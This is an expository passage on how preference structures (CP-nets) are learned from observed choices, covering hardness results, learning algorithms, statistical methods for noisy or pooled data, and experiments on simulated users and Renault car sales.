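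Lang and Mengin prove that the same question is NP-complete for both weak and strong compatibility. A proposed structure is quick to check, but finding one can be slow. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy many conditions whose possibilities are joined by "or". This is also true of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, which is to decide whether a set of clauses with three possibilities each can all be true. Lang and Mengin show how to turn any such set into choices between options that differ in three attributes. If the options never differ in more than two binary attributes, weak compatibility is easy to check.

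Conditional preferences make the constraints longer. Suppose the learner knows that the diner's choice of wine depends on her main course, but doesn't yet know any of her preferences. Offered fish with red or meat with white, she takes the fish. To avoid contradicting her, the CP-net must not contain a chain of improvements from her dinner to the one she rejected. There are two possible routes, and the learner has to block both:

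- The route through meat with red requires her to prefer meat to fish, and white to red with meat. The clause is "fish over meat, or red over white with meat".
- The route through fish with white requires her to prefer white to red with fish, and meat to fish. The clause is "red over white with fish, or fish over meat".

Together, the clauses rule out three of the eight possible nets. Dinners that differ in more attributes have more routes between them, and Lang and Mengin warn that the number of clauses can grow exponentially, even if every attribute has only a few parents.

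### Choices from everything available

Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, argues that people often choose from many combinations rather than just two. A pizzeria customer, for example, can order any combination of the toppings in stock. Siler records an optimal choice as the alternative the person picked and a condition, which lists the attributes that circumstances have fixed.

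Suppose the pizzeria has run out of pepperoni but still has peppers and mushrooms. A customer who orders only mushrooms has rejected three pizzas: one with only peppers, one with both toppings and one with neither. If there are *n* free attributes with two values each and no ties, she prefers the combination she picks to the other 2ⁿ − 1. With ten free toppings, one order is equivalent to 1,023 pairwise comparisons in which she chooses the same pizza each time.

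Siler points out that listing all these comparisons soon becomes impractical. For a CP-net without cycles, the learner needs only the *n* swaps that each change one free topping of the chosen pizza. Each swap shows that the chosen value is best given its parents' values. If this holds for every free attribute, the earlier sweep through the graph ends at the chosen pizza, so the net entails that the chosen pizza beats all the others.

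The three standards of fit also agree when the observed choices are optimal. If the sweep ends at the alternative the person picked, the net entails her choice over everything else that was available; otherwise, it contradicts her choice. The net leaves no trade-off open, because she could have had the best value of every free attribute.

Suppose the learner already knows the graph, and the diner orders fish, white wine and cake from the full menu. Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini's *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items* explains that when the graph is known, an optimal choice gives one row of each attribute's table. Here the rows are fish over meat, white over red with fish, and cake over fruit. The row for wine with meat stays empty however often she orders from the full menu, because she always picks fish. But if the kitchen runs out of fish one evening and she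 orders meat, red wine and cake, this second order lets the learner fill in that row and complete the net.

However, the learner's data must record that the fish had run out. Otherwise, the learner would count the second order as evidence that she prefers meat to fish, which contradicts her first order.

### Purchases without a menu

Gimenez and Mengin observe in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that shops seldom store comparisons between items, but many keep a history of their sales. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) point out in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples* that the item sold is not always the buyer's favourite, which may have been unavailable. An advertisement may also have swayed her, or she may have faced too many options to take in.

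Strictly speaking, a choice from an unknown menu rules out nothing, because the chosen item might have been the only one available. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing the menu's minimum size lets us rule out some rankings. Suppose there are eight possible dinners. If the diner chose from at least two of them, the one she ordered isn't her least favourite, which rules out an eighth of all possible rankings. If she chose from at least five, it is one of her top four, which rules out half.

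Barseghyan and colleagues applied this approach to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim that they pay themselves. They knew which deductibles the insurer offered, but not which ones each household had considered. In their model, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles offered. A learner that assumed every household considered them all would have wrongly treated many of these choices as evidence about how much risk people will accept.

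### Options the person did not notice

Even a complete menu doesn't show which options the person noticed. Without some restriction on what she might have overlooked, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences, because she might each time have considered only the option she chose. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (Cheung, Lin and Sheu, 2026) states formally that, without such a restriction, any pattern of choices fits any preference ranking.

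Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, recover some information about preferences with the modest assumption that removing an option a person overlooks does not change what she notices. Suppose the diner picks cake when the desserts are cake, fruit and ice cream, but picks ice cream when the fruit has run out. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, since she took cake over ice cream and then ice cream over cake. Under the assumption about attention, they still reveal that she prefers cake to fruit. Removing the fruit changed her choice, so she must have noticed it when it was available, and she chose the cake anyway.

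How she ranks the ice cream remains unclear. She may like it best but overlook it whenever there is fruit, or she may like it least but overlook the cake when only cake and ice cream are available. Masatlioglu and colleagues also describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, where the shop never displays one product while another is in stock. She prefers the hidden product but never buys it while the other is in stock, so anyone who inferred her preference by counting her choices would get it backwards.

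*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the same problem in robots that learn what people want. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. These inferences are all wrong because she noticed only one packet. If she had compared two packets, and the robot had assumed she considered both, it would at least have learned which of the two she preferred.

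Freedman and colleagues then simulated a person who demonstrates routes through small grids containing lava, and a robot with an incorrect list of the routes the person could have shown it. They measured the robot's loss, meaning how much worse it performed than it would have with the correct list. When the best route was only on the robot's list, the average loss was 2.06 if that list lacked some of the person's routes and 0.23 if it included them all. When the best route was on both lists, extra routes on the robot's list did no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a longer list. That advice is safest when people rarely overlook their best option. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed a better one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered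 and rejected the better route, and the loss was 0.67.

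## Building the structure when the choices are consistent

Once a learner knows what each choice rules out, it has to find a CP-net that fits all the choices. It cannot try every net. With ten two-valued attributes and at most two parents each, an attribute has 2 possible tables without parents, 18 with one parent and 360 with two. That makes 380 tables per attribute and up to 6 × 10²⁵ nets. Asking people to write their own nets does not work well either. Siler cites studies suggesting that non-experts often struggle to produce a net that matches even their stated preferences.

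Two algorithms avoid the problem by building the net one attribute at a time. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) presents one for choices between two options. Siler adapted it to optimal choices, where people pick from everything available. Both need consistent choices, meaning that at least one net fits them all.

### Adding one attribute at a time

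Dimopoulos and colleagues first proved that fitting a net to pairwise choices is NP-hard, even when each attribute has at most two parents and the options in each pair differ on at most two attributes. Alanazi and colleagues explain that, as a result, no fast algorithm can guarantee accurate predictions from every kind of pairwise choice unless NP-hard problems are easier than most computer scientists believe.

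The algorithm that Dimopoulos and colleagues propose is fast because it looks only for nets that entail the choices in a particularly simple way. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty net.
2. Take an attribute that is not yet in the net. Try to write its table with no parents, then with each single attribute already in the net as its parent, then with each pair, and so on up to the limit.
3. If a table passes the test described below, add the attribute with those parents. If none does, come back to the attribute later, when the net contains more possible parents.
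4. Stop when every attribute is in the net. If a whole round adds nothing, report failure.

The arrows can't form a cycle, because every parent was in the net before its child. Trying small parent sets first keeps out parents that don't affect the preference.

The test in step 2 applies to each choice in which the two options differ on the attribute. The parents' values in the chosen option pick out one row of the table, and their values in the rejected option may pick out another. At least one of these rows must rank the chosen value first. Each choice therefore gives a clause with at most two possibilities, and the algorithm checks whether all the clauses can hold together.

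Computer scientists call this problem *2-SAT*, and it is easy to solve. If one possibility in a clause is false, the other must be true, so a program can fill in a row, follow the consequences, and try the opposite if it reaches a contradiction. In 3-SAT, each clause has three possibilities, so ruling one out still leaves two and the program may have to keep guessing.

Suppose the learner knows nothing about the diner except three choices between dinners. The last three columns show what the wine table must contain to be consistent with each choice, depending on the parent.

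| | She takes | She rejects | No parent | Parent: dessert | Parent: main course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish, white, fruit | fish, red, fruit | white | white with fruit | white with fish |
| 2 | fish, red, fruit | meat, white, fruit | red | red with fruit | red with fish, or red with meat |
| 3 | fish, red, cake | meat, red, fruit | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the algorithm starts with the wine. Without parents, the wine's table has only one row, which would have to put white first to fit choice 1 and red first to fit choice 2, so the algorithm sets the wine aside. The main course differs in choices 2 and 3, and she took the fish both times, so "fish over meat" passes without parents. Dessert differs only in choice 3, which gives "cake over fruit".

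The algorithm now returns to the wine, which can have parents this time. Dessert does not work as the parent, because all four dinners in choices 1 and 2 come with fruit, and the fruit row can't put both wines first. With the main course as the parent, choice 1 requires the fish row to put white first. Choice 2 requires either the fish row or the meat row to put red first, so it must be the meat row. The algorithm has recovered the diner's net, although she never chose between two wines to go with meat.

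A net that passes these tests entails every choice, because the clauses provide a chain of improvements from the rejected option to the chosen one. The chain first changes the attributes whose tables favour the chosen value while their parents still have their values from the rejected option. It changes children before parents, so that those parent values are still in place. It then changes the remaining attributes, parents before children, so that each one changes after its parents have reached their final values. Every step is an improvement, and each attribute that differs changes exactly once. In choice 2, the chain starts from meat, white wine and fruit, changes the wine to red while the main course is still meat, and then changes the meat to fish.

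### Choices the algorithm cannot handle

Dimopoulos and colleagues call an entailment *transparent* if it passes this test for every attribute on which the two options differ. If some net within the parent limit transparently entails all the choices, the algorithm always finds one. Suppose it stopped with some attributes left outside its net. The arrows in the net that fits form no cycle, so at least one of those attributes has no parent among the others. All its parents are already in the algorithm's net, so the algorithm would have tried them, found a table that passed, and added the attribute instead of stopping.

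Swaps always satisfy the condition because their two options agree on all the parents, so both possibilities in the clause refer to the same row. Alanazi and colleagues note that this makes nets with a limited number of parents efficiently learnable from swaps. Transparency is also quick to check, while checking an ordinary entailment can require searching for a long chain. Michael and Papageorgiou gave an efficient way to check transparency in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, which also reported the first experiments on the algorithm.

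Other choices can defeat the algorithm even if a CP-net fits them. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat and pepper sauce to butter sauce, other things equal. She wants white wine only with fish in butter sauce, and red with everything else. She makes three choices:

- With fish in pepper sauce, she takes red over white.
- With meat in butter sauce, she takes red over white.
- She takes fish in pepper sauce with white wine over meat in butter sauce with red.

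Her net entails the last choice. The chain starts from meat in butter sauce with red wine. It changes the meat to fish, then the red wine to white, which is an improvement for fish in butter sauce, and then the butter sauce to pepper sauce. The wine has to change while the dinner has the main course of one option and the sauce of the other. But the algorithm's test uses only the two dinners she was offered. It requires her to prefer white with either fish in pepper sauce or meat in butter sauce, and her other two choices show that she prefers red with both. No set of parents passes the test, so the algorithm reports failure. Such cases are rare in a small net. This diner's net entails 22 comparisons, and 21 of them are transparent.

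Trade-offs cause more trouble. A separable structure fitted the traveller's three choices between plane tickets but did not entail them all, so Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm, which requires entailment, rejects it. The algorithm gives the airport a table without parents, which ranks Heathrow first. The airline needs a parent because she took KLM in one choice and Aeroflot in another, and the airport passes the test for that role. The flight time also needs a parent, and here the airport fails the test but the airline passes. The algorithm therefore builds the conditional net described earlier, although her choices give no evidence for its conditions.

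When there are many attributes, most pairs of options involve a trade-off. Even with the three attributes in the diner's net (main course, wine and dessert), 6 of the 28 pairs do. If a waiter offered her ten pairs at random, the chance that none of them involved a trade-off would be about 9%. For someone with separable preferences over ten two-valued attributes, the net entails a preference in only 11% of all pairs, so nearly nine in ten random pairs would involve a trade-off. Given enough such choices, the algorithm will either add false conditions or fail. It is much better suited to swaps, or to other comparisons chosen to avoid trade-offs.

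### Predicting the next choice

If the choices meet the condition, the learned net will also predict new ones. Dimopoulos and colleagues prove that their algorithm is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learner, meaning that, given enough choices, it will very probably produce a net that makes few mistakes.

The standard argument for such guarantees applies to any learner that fits all its data. If a net fails to entail at least one new choice in ten, the chance that it fits a single random choice is at most 0.9, and the chance that it fits 600 of them is at most 0.9⁶⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. There are at most 6 × 10²⁵ nets with ten attributes and up to two parents each, so the chance that any net this bad fits all 600 choices is at most about 2%. After 600 choices, we can therefore be about 98% confident that the learned net gets more than nine new choices in ten right, although there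 are more than half a million possible pairs. By the same calculation, 100 attributes would require about 10,300 choices, even though there would be more than 10³⁰ alternatives.

The argument assumes that new choices come from the same source as the old ones, so a learner that has seen the diner eat only fish has no guarantee of predicting which wine she wants with meat. It also assumes that some net within the parent limit transparently entails all her choices, which rules out most people who face random pairs. The argument covers only the net's predictions. Several nets may fit the same choices, so one with the wrong parents can still predict well.

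### Reading tables from optimal choices

Siler's algorithm adds attributes in the same order and tries parent sets in the same way, but its test is simpler. It skips any observed choice in which circumstances had fixed the attribute, because that choice gives no evidence about the attribute's table. For each remaining choice, it finds the row that matches the proposed parents' values in the option the person picked, and records the attribute's value in that option as the best one. If the row already contains the opposite preference, the parent set fails. Rows that match none of these choices stay blank.

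In Siler's pizzeria example, a customer always wants pepperoni, and wants peppers only if there is pepperoni. She doesn't want mushrooms on a pizza with pepperoni, but wants them on one with neither pepperoni nor peppers. Suppose the learner sees two of her orders: pepperoni and peppers when everything is in stock, and only mushrooms when the pepperoni has run out.

Only the first order gives evidence about pepperoni, and it shows that she wants it. She had peppers on one pizza and not on the other, so peppers can't have a one-row table. With pepperoni as the parent, the table has separate rows for the two orders, and the test succeeds. Mushrooms also need a parent, and pepperoni works again because she had mushrooms only on the pizza without pepperoni.

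But peppers would work equally well as the parent of mushrooms, since she had mushrooms only on the pizza without peppers. If the algorithm tries peppers first, it will predict that she will order pepperoni and mushrooms when the peppers run out, but she would actually order just pepperoni. If the algorithm saw that order, peppers would fail as the parent, because the pizza would have neither peppers nor mushrooms. Trying small parent sets first keeps the net simple, but it does not ensure that the algorithm finds the right parents.

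Siler proves that this algorithm finds a net without cycles whenever one fits the choices within the parent limit. The argument that the pairwise algorithm can't get stuck applies here too, but doesn't require transparency. An optimal choice determines exactly one row for each free attribute, and a net fits the choice if and only if all those rows put the chosen values first. The test therefore never rejects the parents in a net that fits. It also never involves two alternative possibilities, so it doesn't need 2-SAT.

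Siler also proves that the learned net makes each observed choice the only optimal one in its circumstances, even if many rows are blank. This matters because a completely empty net would also contradict none of the choices, since it would rank no alternative above any other.

The trade-offs that cause problems for the pairwise algorithm are not a problem here. Gimenez and Mengin report that any complete ranking of the alternatives yields a CP-net, and that if this net has no cycles, its best option is the same as the ranking's in all circumstances. A learner that sees only someone's optimal choices can therefore still predict what she will pick next, even if she has firm views about trade-offs that no CP-net could express.

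### How long the search takes

For *n* attributes, *m* observed choices and at most *k* parents per attribute, Siler's algorithm takes time at most proportional to *m* × *n*ᵏ⁺³. It runs for at most *n* rounds, each with at most *n* attributes to place. Each attribute has roughly *n*ᵏ possible parent sets, and testing one means reading *m* choices with *n* attributes each.

Each round of the algorithm places at least one attribute, except a final round that fails, so a learner with ten attributes makes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 attempts to place an attribute. If each attribute can have at most two parents, each attempt tries at most 46 parent sets. The algorithm therefore builds at most 55 × 46 = 2,530 tables to search a space of up to 6 × 10²⁵ nets.

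The parent limit largely determines how long the search takes. With 100 attributes, each has 4,951 possible parent sets of up to two attributes and 161,800 of up to three, so raising the limit from two to three makes the search about 33 times longer. The search would be impractical for a user who considers five or six circumstances at once.

It is difficult to do much better, because a faster way to find parents from random swaps would also be a faster way to learn juntas, which is a well-known problem. A *k-junta* is a yes-or-no function that depends on only *k* of its *n* inputs, and learning one requires finding which inputs those are. The diner's wine table is an example, since whether she prefers white depends on only a few of the dinner's other attributes. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) notes that trying every set of *k* inputs takes time *n*ᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾, and describes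 a substantial improvement on this as a major open problem.

Researchers have reduced the exponent. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the fastest method known at the time for random examples in which every combination of inputs is equally likely. The method takes about *n* to the power 0.6*k* steps. For 100 attributes and five parents, that is about 10⁶ steps instead of 10¹⁰, ignoring constant factors. But equal likelihood is a strong assumption for dinners or pizzas, since people rarely order the combinations they dislike.

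### A hundred simulated users

A net that fits all the observed choices may still predict the person's other preferences poorly. To find out how poorly, Siler generated 100 random nets with ten two-valued attributes and at most two parents each, and treated each net as the true preferences of a simulated user. For each user, Siler drew 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 sets of circumstances at random, computed the optimal choice in each and ran the algorithm on those choices.

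Siler drew the circumstances in two ways. In the constrained version, each attribute was equally likely to be free, fixed at one value or fixed at the other, so circumstances fixed between six and seven of the ten attributes on average. In the freer version, each attribute had a 10% chance of being fixed, as in a pizzeria that occasionally runs out of a topping.

Siler measured agreement between the learned net and the user's net in two ways. The first was the share of comparisons entailed by the user's net that the learned net also entailed. The second was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of comparisons that both nets entail divided by the number that at least one entails. Unlike the first measure, it falls when the learned net entails comparisons that the user's net does not. As a benchmark, Siler also scored a second random net unrelated to the user.

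With the smallest samples, the learned nets did worse on average than the random ones, except on Jaccard similarity in the freer version. As the samples grew, the learned nets came closer to the users' true nets, and did so faster in the constrained version.

Blank rows partly explain the poor start. A net of this size can have up to 35 rows. Five constrained choices contain only about 17 free attributes, so they fill at most about 17 rows on average, and fewer if any repeat. A given attribute also has a 13% chance of not being free in any of the five choices, which leaves its whole table blank. A random net has no blanks, so it ranks every swap and gets about half of them right by chance.

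But when Siler filled in the blanks at random, the scores improved only marginally. The rest of the explanation is probably that the learned nets had too few arrows. The algorithm adds a parent only when the choices require one, and five choices seldom require many. The result is often close to a separable net, which entails only 11% of the pairs however accurate its tables are. A random net usually has more parents, so it entails more comparisons, some of them correct by chance. It also gets many wrong, which Jaccard similarity penalises. This may be why the learned nets scored higher on that measure when the choices were freer.

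Siler attributes the difference between the two versions to how often the choices repeat information. If a customer picks a pizza when every topping is available, she would also pick it when some toppings are fixed in advance, as long as they are fixed the way she wanted. With ten toppings, her order predicts her choice in 1,024 of the 59,049 possible sets of circumstances, while an order made under tight constraints predicts her choice in far fewer.

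However, a second free choice may add nothing. In the freer version, 35% of the choices had no constraints, so a sample of 80 would contain about 28 identical orders. The other choices usually differed from these in only a few places. The learner repeatedly got data on the same rows, which were the ones for the parent values the user liked best.

The rows it missed were those for values the user would avoid if she could. Suppose an attribute has two parents, neither of which has parents of its own. The learner can fill in the row where both parents have their less preferred value only if circumstances force both to those values and leave the attribute itself free. In the constrained version, this happens in one choice out of 27, so 80 choices have a 95% chance of including it at least once. In the freer version, if circumstances are equally likely to impose either value, it happens in about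 one choice out of 444, and the chance falls to 16%.

Siler concludes that the results are discouraging for the kind of case that motivated the algorithm, in which the learner sees only a few choices made from a large and mostly unrestricted menu. A customer who can usually get what she wants gives the learner little evidence about what she would want otherwise, so the learner would do better with a customer whose pizzeria is often out of ingredients.

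The simulated users also never contradicted themselves. A real customer who usually orders pepperoni may order something else one evening because she feels like a change. If she chose from the full menu both times, no net without cycles fits both orders, and the algorithm returns nothing, even if it could have explained all her other orders. If the circumstances differed, the algorithm may find a parent that accounts for the unusual order and treat a whim as a conditional preference.

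## Building the structure when choices conflict or come from many people

Suppose a waiter has recorded a diner's 30 choices between white and red wine. With fish, she chose white 17 times and red three times. With meat, she chose red eight times and white twice. She sometimes chose differently at otherwise identical dinners, so no preference table for wine fits all 30 choices, and an algorithm that requires a perfect fit returns nothing.

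Most people would say that she prefers white with fish and red with meat, and that the other five choices were exceptions. The exceptions could have several causes. She may have misread the wine list or wanted a change. Her choice may depend on something the waiter didn't record, such as the sauce. Or the waiter may have mixed up her orders with her husband's, so the record contains both people's choices. The methods below make different assumptions about the cause, and a method that assumes the wrong cause can build a net that fits the record well but doesn't describe anyone's preferences.

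### Satisfying as many choices as possible

The simplest approach treats contradictions as mistakes and looks for the net that satisfies the most choices. For swaps, this only requires counting. A wine table without parents puts white first and satisfies 19 of the 30 choices. With the main course as the parent, each row puts first the wine that most choices for that course favor, and the table satisfies 25.

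When the options differ in several attributes, a choice can involve two rows of the same table, so counting isn't enough. The 2-SAT test still shows quickly whether any table fits every choice, but finding the table that fits the most choices is NP-hard.

Irrelevant parents are another difficulty, because adding a parent never reduces the number of choices a table satisfies. Suppose that three of the 20 fish dinners came with fruit, and that she happened to drink red with two of those three. If dessert becomes a second parent of the wine, the row for fish and fruit puts red first, and the table satisfies one more choice than before. The learner therefore needs a limit on the number of parents or a penalty for adding them.

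Michael and Papageorgiou took this approach. As Siler explains, they modified the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues so that it chooses each table by solving a maximum-satisfiability problem. Papageorgiou also ran experiments for a master's thesis. Zitis (2018) summarises them in *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, a Greek thesis on how well CP-nets capture people's real preferences. In the first experiments, every training choice was transparently entailed by some net, and the learned nets predicted new choices fairly well. They also did well when the training data included other choices, as long as there was more data.

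The predictions were much worse when people made the choices, by picking between images. Zitis reports several possible reasons. Participants who took the test twice gave different answers the second time, some of the images looked so alike that they may have confused people, and changing one of the experiment's settings improved the results. The results also improved when Papageorgiou used only the answers that people gave consistently, but this is partly to be expected because it removes the answers that are hardest to predict.

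People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any net can predict their choices. Suppose someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions when she retakes a test, and she is equally likely to slip on every question. Each answer then matches her settled preference about 89% of the time, so even a net that described her preferences perfectly would mispredict about one answer in nine.

Contradictory comparisons can also form a loop, as when a diner prefers fish to meat, meat to pasta and pasta to fish. Siler describes a method by Liu and colleagues that gives each comparison a weight, for example the number of times the diner made it. The method finds the loop-free set of comparisons with the greatest total weight and builds a CP-net that entails them. If she chose fish over meat five times, meat over pasta four times and pasta over fish once, the method drops the last comparison.

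This assumes that the loop is a mistake, but her preferences might really run in a loop. LIP6 (2025), a computer science laboratory in Paris, describes a doctoral thesis that adds terms to the usual sum of scores to represent such preferences. A learner using this model could keep all three comparisons, but it could no longer assume that there is a best main course to recommend.

### Testing whether one attribute affects another

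A learner can also calculate how likely the recorded choices would be if the main course had no effect on the wine. Siler describes another method by Liu and colleagues, which assumes that each recorded choice has some probability of being the reverse of what the person prefers. For each attribute and each possible set of parents, the method tests the null hypothesis that these are not the attribute's parents. It adds the arrows only if the data are strong enough evidence against that hypothesis.

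In the waiter's record, the diner drank white 19 times and red 11 times. If the wine had nothing to do with the main course, the chance of at least 17 of the 19 whites falling on the 20 fish evenings would be about one in a thousand, so the arrow is well supported. But suppose the record contained only three choices: white with fish twice and red with meat once. A table without parents can't fit those choices, so an algorithm that requires a perfect fit would add a parent. A statistical test would not add one, because the same pattern would arise by chance one time in three.

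Testing can add arrows that aren't real. Ten attributes have 90 possible arrows, and even if none were real, a learner that accepted each one that passed a test at the usual 5% level would add four or five on average. The tests also rely on mistakes being random. If the diner always takes the first wine on the list, and the list starts with red on meat evenings, the test will show a strong effect of the main course that has nothing to do with her taste.

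Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues (2017), in *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data*, present an algorithm that updates the net as each choice arrives. They describe it as the first to do this for CP-nets with noisy data. The algorithm uses measures from information theory to estimate how much a possible parent helps to explain the choices, and the Hoeffding bound to determine when there is enough data to pick one.

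The bound limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. As a simplified example, suppose the learner is deciding whether the main course or the dessert is the parent of the wine. It scores each new choice +1 if only the main course would have predicted it correctly, −1 if only the dessert would have, and 0 otherwise. If the average score after *N* choices is *ε*, the chance of seeing a lead this large when the main course is really no better than the dessert is at most

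e^(−*N*ε²/2).

The learner needs about 230 choices to bring this down to 1% when the lead is 0.2, and about 920 when the lead is 0.1. It can therefore decide on arrows with large leads early and wait for more data on the others. Labernia and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic and real data.

### Probabilities in the tables

The methods described so far look for one correct net and treat the choices that don't fit it as noise. Bigot and colleagues instead allow for many correct nets, so that they can describe a group of customers, or one person whose preferences depend on something the learner can't observe. Their *probabilistic CP-net* has the same graph as an ordinary one, but each row gives the probability of each ranking. For example, the row for fish might give a probability of 0.85 to ranking white first.

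A probabilistic CP-net therefore describes a population of ordinary CP-nets. To draw a customer from it, we pick a ranking for each row according to the row's probabilities. The probability that fish with white wine is a customer's favourite dinner is

P(fish over meat) × P(white over red, with fish).

This makes the probabilities easy to estimate from a list of items sold, if we assume that each item was some customer's favourite. The probability in the fish row is the share of fish dinners sold with white wine. Calculating the probability that a random customer prefers one given dinner to another is harder. Bigot and colleagues cite *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) for a proof that this problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

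In simulations, Bigot and colleagues gave the learner the correct graph, started every probability at one half, and updated the relevant rows after each observed favourite. They ran 500 trials each for nets with 5, 10 and 15 attributes, and reported that the learner came close to the true probabilities after around 70 observations.

The learner needs to know the graph because sales don't show which way the arrows point. Suppose, using the numbers from one of their examples, that 30% of customers prefer meat, that 10% prefer white wine with meat, and that everyone prefers white with fish. Then 70% of the dinners sold are fish with white, 27% are meat with red, and 3% are meat with white. But we would get the same sales if the wine were the parent and 73% of customers preferred white wine, 4.1% preferred meat with white, and everyone preferred meat with red.

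If the restaurant runs out of red wine, the net with the main course as the parent predicts that 30% of customers will still order meat, while the net with the wine as the parent predicts only 4.1%. To choose between the nets, Bigot and colleagues suggest using the order in which customers make their decisions, if a website fixes that order, or otherwise asking the customers.

### Short codes for common purchases

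Gimenez and Mengin also learn from sales. As in the work on learning lexicographic trees from sales, they assume only that people are more likely to buy what they rank higher, not that every item sold was the buyer's favourite. Their algorithm therefore searches for a net that places common purchases near the top.

To do this, it uses each net to compress the sales record. An alternative's *code* is the smallest set of its values we have to fix to make it the net's best completion. For the original diner, the sweep gives fish, white wine and cake if we fix nothing, so that dinner has an empty code. To get meat, red wine and fruit, we fix the meat, and the sweep fills in red wine and cake. The cake is wrong, so we also fix the fruit, which makes the code "meat, fruit". The code leaves out the red wine because her net already ranks red first with meat.

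In general, the code lists each attribute whose value is not the best given its parents' values. An unusual purchase therefore never rules out a net, but it has a longer code.

The learner minimises the total length of two descriptions, one of the net and one of all the purchases using the net. Statisticians call this the *minimum description length* principle. It penalises parents because each one makes the description of the net longer. With ten two-valued attributes, it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to say which single attribute a code contains, and log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, to say which two. Suppose the current net has unconditional preferences for fish and white wine. An arrow from the main course to the wine shortens the code for meat with red from two attributes to one, which saves at least 2.2 bits each time someone buys it. Describing the arrow takes 3.2 bits to say which of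 the other nine attributes is the parent and one bit for the extra row, plus a little to record that there is a parent at all. About two such dinners save enough bits to offset this. But the arrow also makes the code for meat with white longer, so two dinners are enough only if nobody orders that.

Gimenez and Mengin prove two results about a simpler version of the problem, in which the learner minimises the average code length divided by the number of attributes. One concerns the number of purchases it needs. Suppose there are *n* attributes with at most *d* values and at most *k* parents each. To get within *ε* of the best possible average with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough for the number of purchases to be of the order of

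(d²ᵏ / ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + k ln d + k ln(n + 1)).

The number of attributes has little effect on the amount of data required because it appears only inside a logarithm. For two-valued attributes with up to two parents and a 95% guarantee, going from 10 attributes to 100 increases the amount by about half. With 10 attributes, allowing a third parent makes it about five times larger.

Gimenez and Mengin call this sample complexity low, but the constants in the proof are large. For 48 attributes of this kind and *ε* = 0.05, the formula requires roughly 150,000 purchases, and the guarantee still allows the average code to be 2.4 attributes too long. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for deciding how much data to collect.

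Gimenez and Mengin also prove that finding the best net is NP-complete. They start from the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a graph to eliminate its cycles, and convert any such graph into a sales record in which each arrow would shorten some codes. A CP-net without cycles can't include them all, so a learner that finds the best net has also found the fewest arrows to remove.

Their algorithm therefore looks for a good net, not necessarily the best one. It can start with a net that has no arrows. It then tries every way of adding, deleting or reversing one arrow without creating a cycle. For each resulting net, it fills in the tables by putting the most common value in each row first. It keeps the net with the shortest total description and repeats the process until no change makes the description shorter. This search can miss parents that matter only in combination, because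 adding one of them alone may not shorten the codes overall.

Laing (2020) also introduced a method that scores possible nets against a history of choices.

### Predicting what Renault's customers bought

Gimenez and Mengin tested their method on three sales histories from the car maker Renault. Each lists the cars of one model sold over 12 months and contains no information about the buyers. They learned the nets from 80% of each history and tested them on the rest.

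The test imitates a customer configuring a car online. It reveals the attribute values of each car in the test set one at a time, in random order. Before each value is revealed, the net recommends one based on the values already revealed. The recommendation counts as correct if it matches the car the customer bought. The test repeats this with 100 random orders for each car.

They also tried sorting the cars into three clusters of similar cars and learning a separate net for each. At each step, the program used the net whose best completion had the shortest code.

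| | "Small" | "Medium" | "Big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 27,088 | 14,786 | 17,715 |
| Attributes | 48 | 44 | 87 |
| Accuracy, one CP-net | 84.7% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, three clusters | 88.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy, CP-net converted from a Bayesian network | 84.8% | 87.1% | 90.1% |

Clustering removed between 14% and 24% of the errors, but only when the program picked the right cluster. When it picked one at random, accuracy fell to between 63% and 75%.

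The CP-nets also did better than lexicographic trees, which Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin had learned from the same kind of data. Gimenez and Mengin attribute this mainly to the trees' strong assumption that buyers consider attributes in order of importance.

Bayesian networks did better still on the two histories where they finished. A *Bayesian network* is a graph of probabilities that shows which values tend to occur together. It recommends the most probable value, which can take a long time to compute. On the "big" history, it had not finished after 72 hours. The CP-nets always gave a recommendation within three milliseconds.

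In *Constructing CP-nets from Users Past Behaviors*, Khoshkangini, Pini and colleagues had proposed learning a Bayesian network first and converting it into a CP-net. This worked about as well as learning the CP-net directly (last row of the table).

High accuracy in this test doesn't show that a net describes anyone's preferences. A Bayesian network contains no preferences, yet it predicted the cars better than the CP-nets did. If Renault sold heated seats only with leather, either kind of model could learn to recommend them together, whatever the buyers thought of leather. Some attributes may also have one value that nearly everyone buys. The comparison doesn't include a net without arrows, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from recommending popular values.

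The test also reveals only values the buyer accepted as part of her own car, so it doesn't show what she would have chosen if someone else had fixed one of them, which is the situation a conditional preference describes. This difference matters most when the data come from many people.

### Two diners in one record

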